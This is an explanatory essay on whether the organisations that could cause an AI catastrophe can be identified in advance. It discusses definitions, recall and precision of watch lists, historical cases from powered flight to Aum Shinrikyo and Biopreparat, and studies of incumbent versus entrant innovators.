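# Whether dangerous developers of transformative AI can be identified in advance

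## What identifying a dangerous developer in advance means

Identifying a dangerous developer of artificial intelligence (AI) in advance means working out which organisation could cause a catastrophe with an AI system in time to act. Much of AI governance depends on this. A government that licenses developers has to know whom to license. Companies that agree to slow down together have to know which companies to include, and an intelligence service watching for a secret project has to decide where to look. Many proposals assume that identification is possible because the organisations are few and well known. Whether that is right depends on evidence about past technologies and present costs. It also depends on what counts as knowing who a developer is, which people often understand differently.

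### The terms

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. The developer sets these numbers by training the model on large amounts of data rather than writing them by hand. Training gradually adjusts the parameters until the model performs well.

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition that AI could meet in several ways. It might do everything human scientists do in developing some technology that then remakes the economy. It might do the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016, at about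 the cost of hiring people. Or a technology built around AI, such as autonomous weapons, might drive the transition itself. A system could meet this definition without being an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task that a human can.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) argues that the term "transformative" is still too loose and proposes three levels: AI that irreversibly changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare; AI that changes most areas of life, as electricity did; and AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution. Only the last matches Karnofsky's meaning. Yet nuclear weapons, the example for the lowest level, are among the most dangerous things anyone has built. A developer could therefore be dangerous well before it has transformative AI in Karnofsky's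 sense, and a list of the organisations closest to building it could leave out a dangerous one.

A frontier model is a model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Other definitions are also in use, and *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) concludes that none is agreed. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) defined frontier models by danger, as highly capable models that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 AI Seoul Summit instead defined them by comparison with other models. The comparative definition is easier to apply, but a model stops meeting it when better models arrive, even though the model itself is no safer than before. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) adds that the boundary also shifts with the tools and permissions people give a model, so the choices of the organisation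 that trained it may not be the only ones that matter.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, usually counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication). *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's CSET, calls training compute relatively easy to define, measure and verify, and notes that it correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) is much less sure that it is easy to measure. Developers now use models to generate training data for other models, and regulators could disagree about whether to count the compute used to generate that data. They could also disagree about whether to count the wasted compute when a training run fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy.

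An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Journalists often call such models open source, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that most developers who release weights withhold the training data and training code. It also stresses that a company cannot take back a model it has published. Strangers can then modify the model, and some may do so to cause harm.

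A dangerous developer is an organisation whose AI system causes or enables catastrophic harm, whether by intent, neglect or accident. The term differs from "frontier developer", which *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) defines as any organisation that develops frontier models. Most frontier developers may never cause a catastrophe, and one could come from an organisation with far less capable models.

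The definition leaves out some risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and counts labour market disruption as systemic. That disruption would probably come from thousands of firms adopting AI at once, so identifying dangerous developers in advance would do little to prevent it.

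### Who can build it, who builds it first, who handles it badly

People who say "we know who the developers are" may mean that they know who will be able to build a dangerous system, who will build one first, or who will handle one dangerously. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss the case of o1, a model OpenAI released in September 2024 and had trained to reason through a problem before answering. It did much better than other models at mathematics and coding. OpenAI was first, but Google, the Chinese company DeepSeek and nearly every other company at the frontier later proved able to build models that worked in a similar way. Suppose, hypothetically, that the method had been dangerous in the wrong hands, and that one of the later companies had guarded it so carelessly that a foreign government stole it and built a powerful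 system of its own. (Ball and Ramakrishnan use a theft of this kind as an example of a risk unrelated to the properties of the developer's own model.) The company that handled the method dangerously would have been neither the first to have it nor unusually capable, and the government that stole it might not have been on anyone's list of AI developers.

By the definition above, the careless company and the thief would both be dangerous developers if a catastrophe followed, because the company would have enabled it and the thief would have caused it. An observer who had watched only the race between the leading companies would have had a fair chance of naming OpenAI, but no particular reason to name the careless company or the thief.

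The information needed also differs. Knowing about money, computer chips and skilled staff helps in judging who can build a system. Predicting who will be first means comparing rivals who may be only months apart, and luck has a large effect on the result. Predicting who will handle the system badly requires knowing about security, management and motives, which outsiders see poorly and which can change when the leadership does.

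### By name, by short list, by criterion

Advance identification also varies in strength. The strongest form is identification by name, where someone says which organisation will be the dangerous one. Identification by short list is weaker, because the organisation is among a few candidates and nobody can say which it is. Identification by criterion is weaker still, because someone states a test that the dangerous developer will meet without knowing who will meet it. Ball and Ramakrishnan give a sample test that would cover any developer, including one founded after the test was written, that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to in the current one.

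Identifications also differ in lead time, the time between when a developer is identified and when it gains the dangerous capability. Naming the right developer a week ahead may be less useful than having a rough short list five years ahead.

Companies negotiating an agreement among themselves need names. An agreement binds the organisations that sign it, so the negotiators must know every organisation whose absence would ruin the deal, early enough to bring it in. A short list will do for the invitations, provided that it is complete; inviting a few companies that turn out not to matter makes the talks slower but doesn't defeat the purpose. A criterion alone won't do, because a company that does not exist yet cannot sign anything. (The parties could agree to press newcomers to join, but then they would be relying on someone to spot the newcomers.)

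Legislators can write a rule without naming dangerous developers in advance, but they need a criterion for what the rule covers. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), explains that nobody can comply with a rule or enforce it without some way to determine whether a given product falls within it. How much warning a criterion gives depends on when a developer meets it. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts and knows its planned spending even earlier, whereas a direct test for dangerous capabilities may give a result only once the capabilities exist. However, LawAI describes training compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so legislators who want early warning have to accept a less direct measure of risk.

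An intelligence service has the hardest job, because it may be looking for an organisation that does not want to be found. A legal criterion works largely through developers who report that they meet it, and the owner of a secret project will not report. The service would have to choose its own criterion, such as unusual chip purchases, use it to draw up a short list of places to watch, and then find a name and a location. It would also need the most lead time, since each step takes time and a government will want to be confident before it acts. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that regulators could see who was scaling up by tracking compute and energy as long as progress came mainly from ever larger training runs, but that their job may become harder in future.

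### How good does a list have to be?

Recall and precision are useful for grading a list of suspected dangerous developers after the fact. Recall is the share of dangerous developers that the list included. Precision is the share of developers on the list that turned out to be dangerous.

Suppose an agency lists 20 organisations it considers dangerous. Later, 6 organisations turn out to be dangerous, and 5 of those were on the list. The list's recall is 5/6, or 83%, and its precision is 5/20, or 25%. An agency can easily do well on either measure alone. If it listed every technology company in the world, its recall would be close to 100% and its precision close to zero. If it listed a single organisation and happened to be right, its precision would be 100%, but its recall would be only 1/6, or 17%.

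Low precision subjects some organisations to needless scrutiny, 15 of them in the example. Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that a rule covering too many firms will divert regulators from the risks that most need attention. These problems are mostly bearable, but low recall may not be if a single missed organisation is enough to cause the catastrophe.

Suppose that 5 developers will turn out to be dangerous, and that the agency lists each of them with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. On average it catches 4.5 of the 5, for a recall of 90%, which sounds excellent. But the probability that it catches all 5 is

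0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59,

so there is a 41% chance that at least one dangerous developer is missing from the list. With 10 dangerous developers the probability of a complete list falls to 0.35. To have a 90% chance of catching all 5, the agency would need to list each one with a probability of about 0.98.

Independence is a strong assumption here. An agency that misses one developer because it didn't think to look in a certain country will probably miss others there too. If the agency always catches either all 5 or none, the probability of a complete list rises to 0.9, but there is a 0.1 probability that it misses all 5. If the misses never coincide, the probability of a complete list drops to 0.5. Any other pattern of dependence gives a probability between 0.5 and 0.9.

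An incomplete list is still useful. The calculation treats every missed developer as certain to cause a catastrophe, but in advance one can only say that a developer might. Suppose each unwatched developer had a one in five chance of causing one, again independently. The probability of a catastrophe would then be 67% with five unwatched developers and 20% with one. Finding four of the five would be well worth the trouble, assuming (optimistically) that finding a developer is enough to stop it, but it would not justify the claim that the danger is under control.

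An agency cannot calculate its recall, the share of dangerous developers it has identified, at the time. Nobody yet knows which organisations will turn out to be dangerous, so the agency cannot count the ones it has missed.

### Few and known, or open and widening

On one view, the developers are few and known. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten firms at the frontier in the United States in 2025, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its systems. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) holds that, now and in the coming years, only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so a government could know about all of them. Newcomers would have little time to catch up if AGI arrives soon. In *AGI Timelines in Governance*, simeon_c (2022) gave an 85% chance that AGI built before 2030 would come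 from an organisation already trying to build it.

On the opposing view, the set of developers who could be dangerous will grow. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, a forum post, argues that better algorithms will keep lowering the cost of training a model with weapons capabilities, whether or not anyone publishes such a model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) warns that controlling what developers build becomes less feasible as their number grows. *AGI in a vulnerable world* (Bergal, 2020) describes a possible future in which very many people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one.

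These views conflict less than they seem to. The frontier may stay in the hands of a few companies because staying there gets more expensive, while more organisations become able to reach a given dangerous level of capability every year. The two camps disagree more deeply about how much happens before the latecomers arrive. A commenter replying to Bergal thought her scenario unlikely because a few people will be able to build AGI before many can, one of them probably will, and things will then get much better or much worse very quickly. If that is right, a short list of the present leaders might be nearly enough, but if the first AGI leaves the world much as it was, the list has to include every later developer too.

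## Case histories: were earlier pioneers foreseen?

For some earlier technologies, there is a good record of what people expected before an organisation first built them, so the same four questions can be asked of each. Whom did informed observers expect to be first? Was the actual pioneer on their list? What signs could an outsider have seen, and how early? Who knew but did not tell? Four of the cases below are inventions: powered flight, the laser, the private human genome project and the first satellite. The other three are dangers: a secret Soviet weapons programme, a Japanese cult and the first gene-edited babies. Nuclear weapons need separate treatment because governments made dozens of forecasts about them.

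### Powered flight

Most enthusiasts in 1903 would have bet on Samuel Langley to build the first airplane, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *To Fly!*. Langley was an astrophysicist who ran the Smithsonian Institution and had worked on flight since 1886. In 1898 he obtained $50,000 from the War Department for a machine that could carry a man, according to Invention & Technology's *The Feud Between The Wright Brothers & The Smithsonian*. Other plausible candidates were Thomas Edison, Hiram Maxim, Alexander Graham Bell and the engineer Octave Chanute, whom Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Five Smart Men Who Didn't Invent the Airplane* (1990) covers along with Langley. Wilbur and Orville Wright, who succeeded in 1903, owned a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio.

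Still, a careful reader of the technical press could have found the Wrights. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's chronology, *Wilbur and Orville Wright*, dates Wilbur's first articles on flight to July 1901. That September he told a society of engineers in Chicago that the accepted figures for air pressure on curved wings seemed to be wrong, and the society printed the lecture in December. *Scientific American* described the brothers' gliders in February 1902, and a French journal published scale drawings of their latest glider in August 1903.

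Langley, the favourite, had particular reason to notice the Wrights. One of his former assistants spent a month at their camp in 1901, and in October 1902 Langley himself wrote to ask the brothers about their "special curved surfaces". On 28 October 1903, seven weeks before the first powered flight, Langley's own institution, the Smithsonian, reprinted and distributed Wilbur's Chicago lecture.

From all this, the public could tell that the Wrights were good at gliding, but few people knew that they planned to add an engine. One who did was Chanute, who visited them and wrote to them often. In June 1903 he told the brothers that their approach, in which the pilot balances the machine, would probably succeed before his own, in which the machine balances itself. This is the closest thing to an identification by name, about six months before their first powered flight. But Chanute was comparing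 the Wrights with himself, not with Langley, and the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission takes the remark from an account that Wilbur gave in 1911, when he was famous.

Chanute also kept the secret. In a letter of 12 September, *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* (Chanute, 1903), he assured Wilbur that nobody had learned the year's plans from him. Six weeks later he was still keeping them from Patrick Alexander, a British enthusiast who hoped to visit, and wrote, "It is a marvel to me that the newspapers have not yet spotted you."

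Choosing between Langley and the Wrights meant judging what made flight difficult. Langley and his engineer put most of their effort into a light, powerful engine. The Wrights thought the hard part was balance and steering, and they spent years on gliders before building an engine. An observer who thought power was the problem would reasonably have backed Langley until his machine fell into the Potomac on 7 October 1903. Two days later, a *New York Times* editorial suggested that a working flying machine might take from one million to ten million years. EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* points out that the Wrights flew 69 days after the editorial. That November, after a discouraging talk with Chanute about their engine, the Wrights themselves had put their chances at even or worse.

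### The laser

A laser amplifies light by making excited atoms release it in step. The physicist Charles Townes built the maser, which does the same with microwaves, in the early 1950s. In December 1958 he and Arthur Schawlow of Bell Laboratories published a paper on how to extend the idea to light. Bell Labs fully expected to win the race that followed. *And then there was light* (Rigby, 2010) lists its competitors: Columbia University, General Electric, IBM, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, RCA, Westinghouse and the defence contractor TRG. TRG had asked the Pentagon's new research agency for $300,000 and received $999,000, according to Hecht's *The Discovery of the Laser*.

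Theodore Maiman won the race to build the first laser. He worked at Hughes Research Laboratories, which belonged to an aircraft company. APS's *Hughes Research Laboratories* gives his budget as $50,000 over nine months and says it was granted grudgingly. Rigby calls him the dark horse of the race and reports that people had expected the advance to come from Bell Labs or another well-funded group.

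Maiman had some visibility in the field, however. In September 1959 he spoke at its main conference about an unusually compact ruby maser he had built. At the same meeting Schawlow argued that pink ruby would not work in a laser. A laser needs more atoms in the excited state than in the state they fall back to. In pink ruby they fall back to the ground state, where nearly all atoms normally sit, so one has to lift about half of them out of it. A published measurement also indicated that ruby re-emitted only 1% of the light it absorbed. Maiman repeated the measurement and got about 75% by Rigby's account, or nearly 100% by Hecht's. He then gave up on the continuous beam that most groups wanted and used a photographic flashlamp, which for an instant is much brighter than any arc lamp. With it, he got his ruby laser to work on 16 May 1960.

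Nelson, Collins and Kaiser (2010), who worked at Bell Labs, recall in *Bell Labs and the ruby laser* that Schawlow and two colleagues there found in December 1959 that pink ruby did fluoresce efficiently. This removed one objection to a ruby laser five months before Maiman succeeded. But the ground-state problem remained, and nobody at Bell Labs built a pink ruby laser until the newspapers reported that Maiman had.

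The best public clue was a paper Maiman published in June 1960, which reported that a flashlamp had partly emptied ruby's ground state, but it came too late to be useful because he already had a working laser. Hughes kept the laser quiet for 52 days while Maiman checked the result and tried to publish it. The editor of *Physical Review Letters*, one of the few outsiders who knew, rejected Maiman's report of the laser without sending it to a referee because he was tired of minor papers on masers. Hughes called a press conference for 7 July after a colleague of Maiman's warned that Columbia was close to success, though Columbia was in fact far from it. When the news broke, Ali Javan, who led one of the Bell Labs efforts, said firmly that he did not believe it.

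Nelson and colleagues maintain that Maiman's first crystal never reached the threshold at which true laser oscillation begins, and that Bell Labs observed this threshold on 1 August. By Rigby's chronology, Maiman had already observed it on 20 July with a better crystal, so the outsider was first whether or not a laser must reach that threshold. TRG had a ruby laser working within three weeks of the press conference, using press reports that showed a photograph of the wrong device. Somebody who feared lasers would have gained little from knowing Maiman's name in advance, because half a dozen laboratories could copy him within the summer.

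### The private genome project

The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international consortium, began in 1990 and for eight years was largely alone in trying to sequence the human genome, as Science News' *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone* describes. In May 1998, the geneticist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, later named Celera, to do the same. The Scientist's *Privatizing the Human Genome?* compares the two plans. The public project had a budget of $3 billion and was due to finish in 2005, while the company planned to finish by 2001 for $150 million to $300 million.

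The leaders of the public genome project did not foresee Venter's partnership with Perkin-Elmer, although both partners were well known. Venter ran a prominent genome institute. Perkin-Elmer owned the firm that supplied sequencing machines to almost every genome laboratory, including the project's own, and it had a faster model coming. Sulston (2002) recounts in *The Common Thread* that Francis Collins, the project's American head, learned who Venter's commercial partner was only at a meeting in an airport lounge outside Washington. A list of likely rivals that included only other genome laboratories would have left out the supplier, which knew before its customers did how fast the next machine would be.

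Experts also disagreed about the method. The public project mapped each region of the genome before sequencing it. Celera planned to break the whole genome into random fragments, sequence them all, and have computers put them in order. Scientists on the public side said this would yield a rough draft with many holes, if it worked at all. Within months, however, their leaders promised their own working draft by the end of 2001, according to The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003*. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000. NHGRI's *1998* notes that Celera had drawn on many of the public project's resources, so the result was not a clean test of its method.

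Identification therefore failed until May 1998, when the company identified itself. That left about two years to react.

### Sputnik

The Soviet Union also announced its satellite plan in advance. In the summer of 1955 the White House said that the United States would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a joint research programme running from July 1957 to the end of 1958. Four days later the Soviet physicist Leonid Sedov told reporters in Copenhagen that his country would launch one too. In March 1957 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could put a satellite into orbit that year. In June a Soviet magazine for radio amateurs published the frequencies to listen to. Sputnik went up on 4 October 1957, 26 months after Sedov's announcement.

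Only two countries were building rockets large enough to launch a satellite before Sputnik, so the list of candidates was short. The launch still astonished much of the American public. People had heard the Soviet announcement but discounted it, partly because they thought the Soviet Union was technically backward. The Soviet government kept some details secret, including the launch date and the identity of its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, whom it did not name publicly until he died in 1966. An observer could therefore know which country was building the rocket without knowing which person or bureau was doing the work.

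### Experts disagreed about what would work

Langley misjudged which part of flight was hard, Schawlow ruled out the crystal that worked, and the public genome scientists doubted Celera's method. Korzekwa (2022) argues in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* that this is typical. He spent part of several years studying technological breakthroughs for AI Impacts, a research group that looks to past technologies for evidence about AI. In nearly every case, he found that the relevant experts disagreed about which methods would work until one did. The engineers of the first transatlantic telegraph cable disagreed about how signals travel along a very long wire. Doubts and misunderstandings about penicillin held it back for about ten years.

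Disagreement of this kind makes the winner hard to predict, because each team commits to a method. Suppose four methods look equally promising and a different team is working on each. An observer then cannot give any team more than a 25% chance of being first, however well he knows the teams. If there is also a 30% chance that the winning method is one that experts have dismissed, as they dismissed pink ruby, each team's chance drops to 17.5%, and a short list of all four will miss the winner 30% of the time. Spying on the teams would not help much, because they don't know which method will work either.

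Korzekwa describes three other patterns: the first version of a technology is usually terrible, progress often speeds up once it exists, and lesser-known advances tend to come shortly before the famous one. The first two matter for lead time. The Wrights' first powered flight covered 120 feet, and Maiman's first laser did not make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication. So a pioneer can succeed and still look unimpressive just before rapid improvement begins. Korzekwa names the first nuclear weapon as the clearest exception to the pattern of poor first versions, because the Manhattan Project had to build something usable from the start. He thinks AI could be an exception too if a state put billions of dollars into it.

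Korzekwa wanted to present these patterns rather than prove them. He looked for counterexamples but did not analyse them seriously, and he gave roughly even odds that at least one pattern is mostly wrong. His sample came from a project on sudden jumps in technology, which took suggestions from people and favoured advances that are easy to measure. A reader objected that computers, guns and mobile phones had developed without such jumps, and that AI might resemble big ships, which people mostly get by scaling up what they already have. Korzekwa accepted the first objection as basically right and did not think the second was crazy, though he doubted that AI would develop that way. If it did, disagreement about methods would matter less, money would matter more, and the winner would be easier to guess.

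### Biopreparat

In the three dangerous cases, the method was much better known. Microbiologists knew how to grow anthrax, chemists knew how to make nerve gas, and by 2018 many laboratories could edit an embryo. Outsiders failed to identify the actors mainly because they were hiding or nobody was looking for them.

In the Soviet case, Western governments identified the right country but not the organisation. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, in 1972, and American intelligence suspected in the following years that it was cheating. In the mid-1970s the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian body for making vaccines and medicines. It did make some, but it also served as cover for tens of thousands of people working on weapons.

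The most visible sign was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, while American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city. Experts outside government were divided, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, whom the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had consulted, found the Soviet explanation plausible. He later led the team that disproved it in 1994 by showing that the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Even a correct explanation in 1979 would have implicated the army, which ran the laboratory, and not Biopreparat.

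Outsiders learned the scale of the programme in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. Biopreparat was by then about fifteen years old, and thousands of its employees had known at least part of the truth and told nobody abroad. The British and American governments also kept Pasechnik's account quiet and pressed the Soviet leadership in private, because they did not want to damage Mikhail Gorbachev. An intelligence service may therefore identify a dangerous developer years before the public learns of it.

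### Aum Shinrikyo

Nobody who worried about chemical terrorism in the early 1990s seems to have considered Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement that recruited science graduates and expected the end of the world. Specialists mostly watched states and political groups, and many shared the view, put forward by Brian Jenkins of the RAND Corporation in the 1970s, that terrorists wanted an audience more than a high death toll. A US Senate subcommittee found in 1995 that American intelligence agencies had not been following the group.

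People near Aum had seen warning signs. A lawyer acting against the group disappeared in 1989 with his wife and baby son, and an Aum badge was found in their home. In the summer of 1993, neighbours of its Tokyo building complained of a foul smell, which came from an attempt to spread anthrax. The attempt hurt nobody because the group had used a harmless vaccine strain, and its work on botulinum toxin failed too. Anyone listing groups that wanted to kill on a large scale should have included Aum, even though it was not able to make biological weapons.

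Aum Shinrikyo had more success with chemical weapons. On 27 June 1994 members released the nerve gas sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed seven people. The police first suspected a local man whose wife had been poisoned in the attack. Late that year investigators found traces of a sarin by-product in the soil near an Aum compound, and the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported this on 1 January 1995. The police were preparing raids on the group when members attacked the Tokyo subway on 20 March, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

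So the authorities had a strong lead before the second, much larger attack, but only because there had been a first. The 78 days between the newspaper report and the subway attack would have been enough for a search, but not for the police to become as certain as they wanted to be. Japanese police were also wary of moving against a registered religion.

### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. The harm was limited to a few children, but the case is unusually informative because reporters later worked out who had known beforehand.

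Specialists had expected somebody to start a pregnancy with edited embryos. An international summit in 2015 had called it irresponsible to proceed until safety and social consensus were much better established, a warning that would have made little sense unless people thought somebody might go ahead. Anyone listing likely candidates would probably have started with the teams in Guangzhou and Oregon that had already published experiments on human embryos. He Jiankui, who went ahead, had trained as a physicist and ran a sequencing company in Shenzhen. He had given talks on embryo editing at American meetings but had not said there that he meant to start a pregnancy. A journalist found his entry in the Chinese register of clinical trials, but it dates from early November 2018, after the twins were born.

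In private, He Jiankui was much more open. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that in 2016, about two years before the birth, he had told Stephen Quake, his former supervisor at Stanford University, of his intention. Quake objected and then urged him to get ethical approval. Matthew Porteus, also at Stanford, told him the idea was reckless. William Hurlbut, at Stanford too, argued with him at length about its ethics, and later said he had suspected a pregnancy but had not been told of one. Mark DeWitt, at Berkeley, advised him against it. In April 2018 He Jiankui emailed the Nobel laureate Craig Mello that a woman was pregnant. In emails obtained by the Associated Press, Mello disapproved and asked not to be kept informed. He remained a scientific adviser to He Jiankui's company for another seven months.

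The people He Jiankui confided in stayed silent for ordinary reasons. Some thought they had talked him out of the work, others thought a Chinese hospital had approved it, and several said later that they had not known whom to tell. Stanford reviewed the conduct of its three scientists and cleared them. Any of these confidants could have named He in 2017 with a phone call, without any skill at forecasting. Chanute was in much the same position in 1903, though he had no reason to think that silence would do any harm.

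### How far seven cases can be trusted

Historians favour surprising stories, and the Wright brothers, two bicycle makers who beat the Smithsonian to powered flight, make a better story than a favourite who wins. Suppose that observers correctly expect 70 of every 100 pioneers, and that writers retell a surprise five times as often as an expected result. There would then be 150 stories of surprise for every 70 of successful prediction, and a reader would conclude that about two thirds of pioneers come as a surprise, when the true share is 30%. Hidden programmes bias the record in the opposite direction, because those that never came to light are missing from it.

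Seven cases is also a small sample. Suppose the cases had been drawn at random and outsiders had failed to name the pioneer in all seven, which is worse than what happened. If observers normally succeed 20% of the time, that result would still occur about one time in five (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). Estimating how often newcomers beat established organisations would require far more cases. But a few cases can refute a universal claim, and these show that the well-funded favourite does not always get there first and that a large programme can stay hidden for more than a decade.

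The signs look clearer now than they did then. James Tobin, whose book on the Wrights was excerpted in Smithsonian Magazine, remarks that 17 December 1903 now seems obviously the day when flight happened, but that at the time the brothers' claim was one of many. To judge whether their articles were a good sign, one would need to know how many other people published on gliders in 1901 and never flew. The same is true of bad smells in Tokyo and of scientists who boast to colleagues about reckless plans. The histories record the signs that preceded a success or a disaster and leave out the false alarms. They can therefore suggest what a watcher might have caught (recall), but they provide almost no evidence of how many innocent people he would have had to investigate (precision).

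AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for efforts, successful or not, to head off novel threats a decade or more ahead. It examined 20 leads for about half an hour each and found no clear example comparable to the physicist Leo Szilard, who worked in the 1930s to keep research on nuclear chain reactions secret. The survey is about foreseeing dangers, which should be easier than foreseeing who will cause them.

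The table ranks the seven cases by the strongest identification anyone outside the project made. For the inventions, the lead time ends at the first success.

| Case | Strongest identification by an outsider | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Sputnik | By name, in public, after the Soviet announcement; the designer stayed secret | 26 months |
| Celera | By name, in public, but only after the company announced itself | About 2 years |
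| Gene-edited babies | By name, in private, among colleagues whom He told; the public had at most a criterion | About 2 years in private, none in public |
| Powered flight | By name, in private, by Chanute (on Wilbur Wright's later account); most observers expected Langley | About 6 months in private, none in public |
| Biopreparat | The country by name, the organisation not until 1989 | None; the organisation's name came about 15 years late |
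| Aum Shinrikyo | None before the first sarin attack; by name before the second | None; about 11 weeks from the press report to the subway attack |
| Laser | None; observers expected Bell Labs or another well-funded group | None |

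## Statistical studies of who makes breakthroughs

Some researchers have compiled lists of innovations, ranging from dozens to millions, and recorded who made each one. They studied who succeeds at building something, not who handles it dangerously. Still, their results can help draw up a short list of possible developers, because they indicate whether to focus on organisations that already lead a field (incumbents) or newcomers (entrants), and whether to look for lone inventors. They also indicate how much anyone would gain by stopping the likely winner.

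### Incumbents and entrants

Business writers often claim that newcomers make the breakthroughs. *The Incumbent's Curse?* (Chandy and Tellis, 2000) quotes a newspaper as saying that leadership in typewriters passed from Remington to Underwood, IBM, Wang and Microsoft, and that no leader ever pioneered the next stage. *The Sources of Invention* (Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman, 1958), a collection of case histories of twentieth-century inventions, gave the individual inventor a large role. There are also theoretical reasons to expect entrants to win, since an incumbent earns money from the product that a breakthrough would replace, and its staff and procedures suit the old technology. But an incumbent also has money, customers and access to shops.

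Chandy and Tellis wanted a sample of innovations that nobody had picked for making a good story. They took the 49 categories of consumer durables and office products that sold more than a million units in 1994, and searched histories and old periodicals for the most significant innovations in each since 1850. They found 93, and could get reliable data on 64. Three experts rated how different each innovation's core technology was from that of the previous generation of products, and how much better the innovation was for users. An innovation counted as radical if it averaged at least 5 out of 9 on each scale, and 53 did. Chandy and Tellis defined the innovator as the first firm to sell the product, and counted it as an incumbent if it was already selling the previous generation.

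Entrants introduced 53% of the radical innovations and incumbents 47%, but the pattern reversed over time. Entrants introduced 73% of the innovations before the Second World War, while incumbents introduced 74% of those after it. Innovation also shifted from smaller to larger firms. Firms with up to 2,500 employees introduced 83% of the older innovations, and larger firms introduced 74% of the recent ones.

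A list of all the incumbents would therefore have had a recall of 27% before the war and 74% after it. The postwar figure is uncertain because the percentages imply that only 23 of the innovations came after the war, 17 of them from incumbents. If those 23 were a random sample, incumbents' true share could plausibly be from about 54% to 87%.

Even if incumbents reliably tended to win, a forecaster would still have to choose among several of them. Hattori-Seiko, Hamilton and a big Swiss group all made mechanical watches. Hattori-Seiko sold the first analogue quartz watch, in 1969, and Hamilton sold the first digital one, but the Swiss group adopted quartz late, after its position had weakened considerably.

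Entrants are even harder to list because there are so many of them. Firms with 2,500 or more employees never made up more than 0.25% of American manufacturers in the period for which Chandy and Tellis had census figures, yet large firms accounted for 42% of the radical innovations in the whole sample. Entrants as a group can produce half of the radical innovations even if each one is too unlikely to produce one to be worth watching. An agency worried about entrants would do better to use a criterion than a list of names.

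Chandy and Tellis suggest two reasons for the reversal, without claiming to have proved either. Newer technologies may be complex enough that money and laboratories matter more, and large companies split into independent divisions that could compete with one another. Hattori-Seiko's quartz watch, for example, came from a contest between two of its divisions. The postwar pattern may not have lasted, however. Their sample ends in 1998, and *American Independent Inventors in an Era of Corporate R&D* describes a resurgence of independent inventors at the turn of the twenty-first century, after decades in which corporate laboratories had overshadowed them.

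In *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, Tushman and Anderson (1986) had already offered a more general explanation of when incumbents win. They studied the cement, minicomputer and airline industries from the start of each to 1980, looking for technological discontinuities, or sudden advances well beyond the usual rate of improvement. They called a discontinuity competence-enhancing if it built on the skills of existing firms and competence-destroying if it made those skills obsolete. For example, a watchmaker who buys a more precise lathe still needs his craftsmen's skills, but if he switches to quartz, he no longer needs much of what they know about springs and gears. Tushman and Anderson concluded that existing firms initiate competence-enhancing changes and new firms initiate competence-destroying ones.

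The distinction is useful, but the evidence for it is thin. The study covered only three industries, and Chandy and Tellis class it among those that used convenience samples. Identifying which skills a change destroyed is also much easier after the firms that had them have gone bankrupt. A forecaster has to judge beforehand which skills the next advance will need, and experts disagreed about this before the first airplane and the first laser.

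### Lone inventors and small teams

Singh and Fleming (2010), in *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs*, examined more than half a million patents and judged an invention's importance by how often later patents cited it. Inventors who worked alone were less likely than teams to produce a breakthrough and more likely to produce a very poor invention. Singh and Fleming attribute this to team members weeding out each other's bad ideas and having more ideas to combine. *Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions* counters that the advantage of teams depends on how far an invention can be divided into parts. A team has an obvious advantage when its members can each take a part, but it may have none when one person has to keep the whole design in mind.

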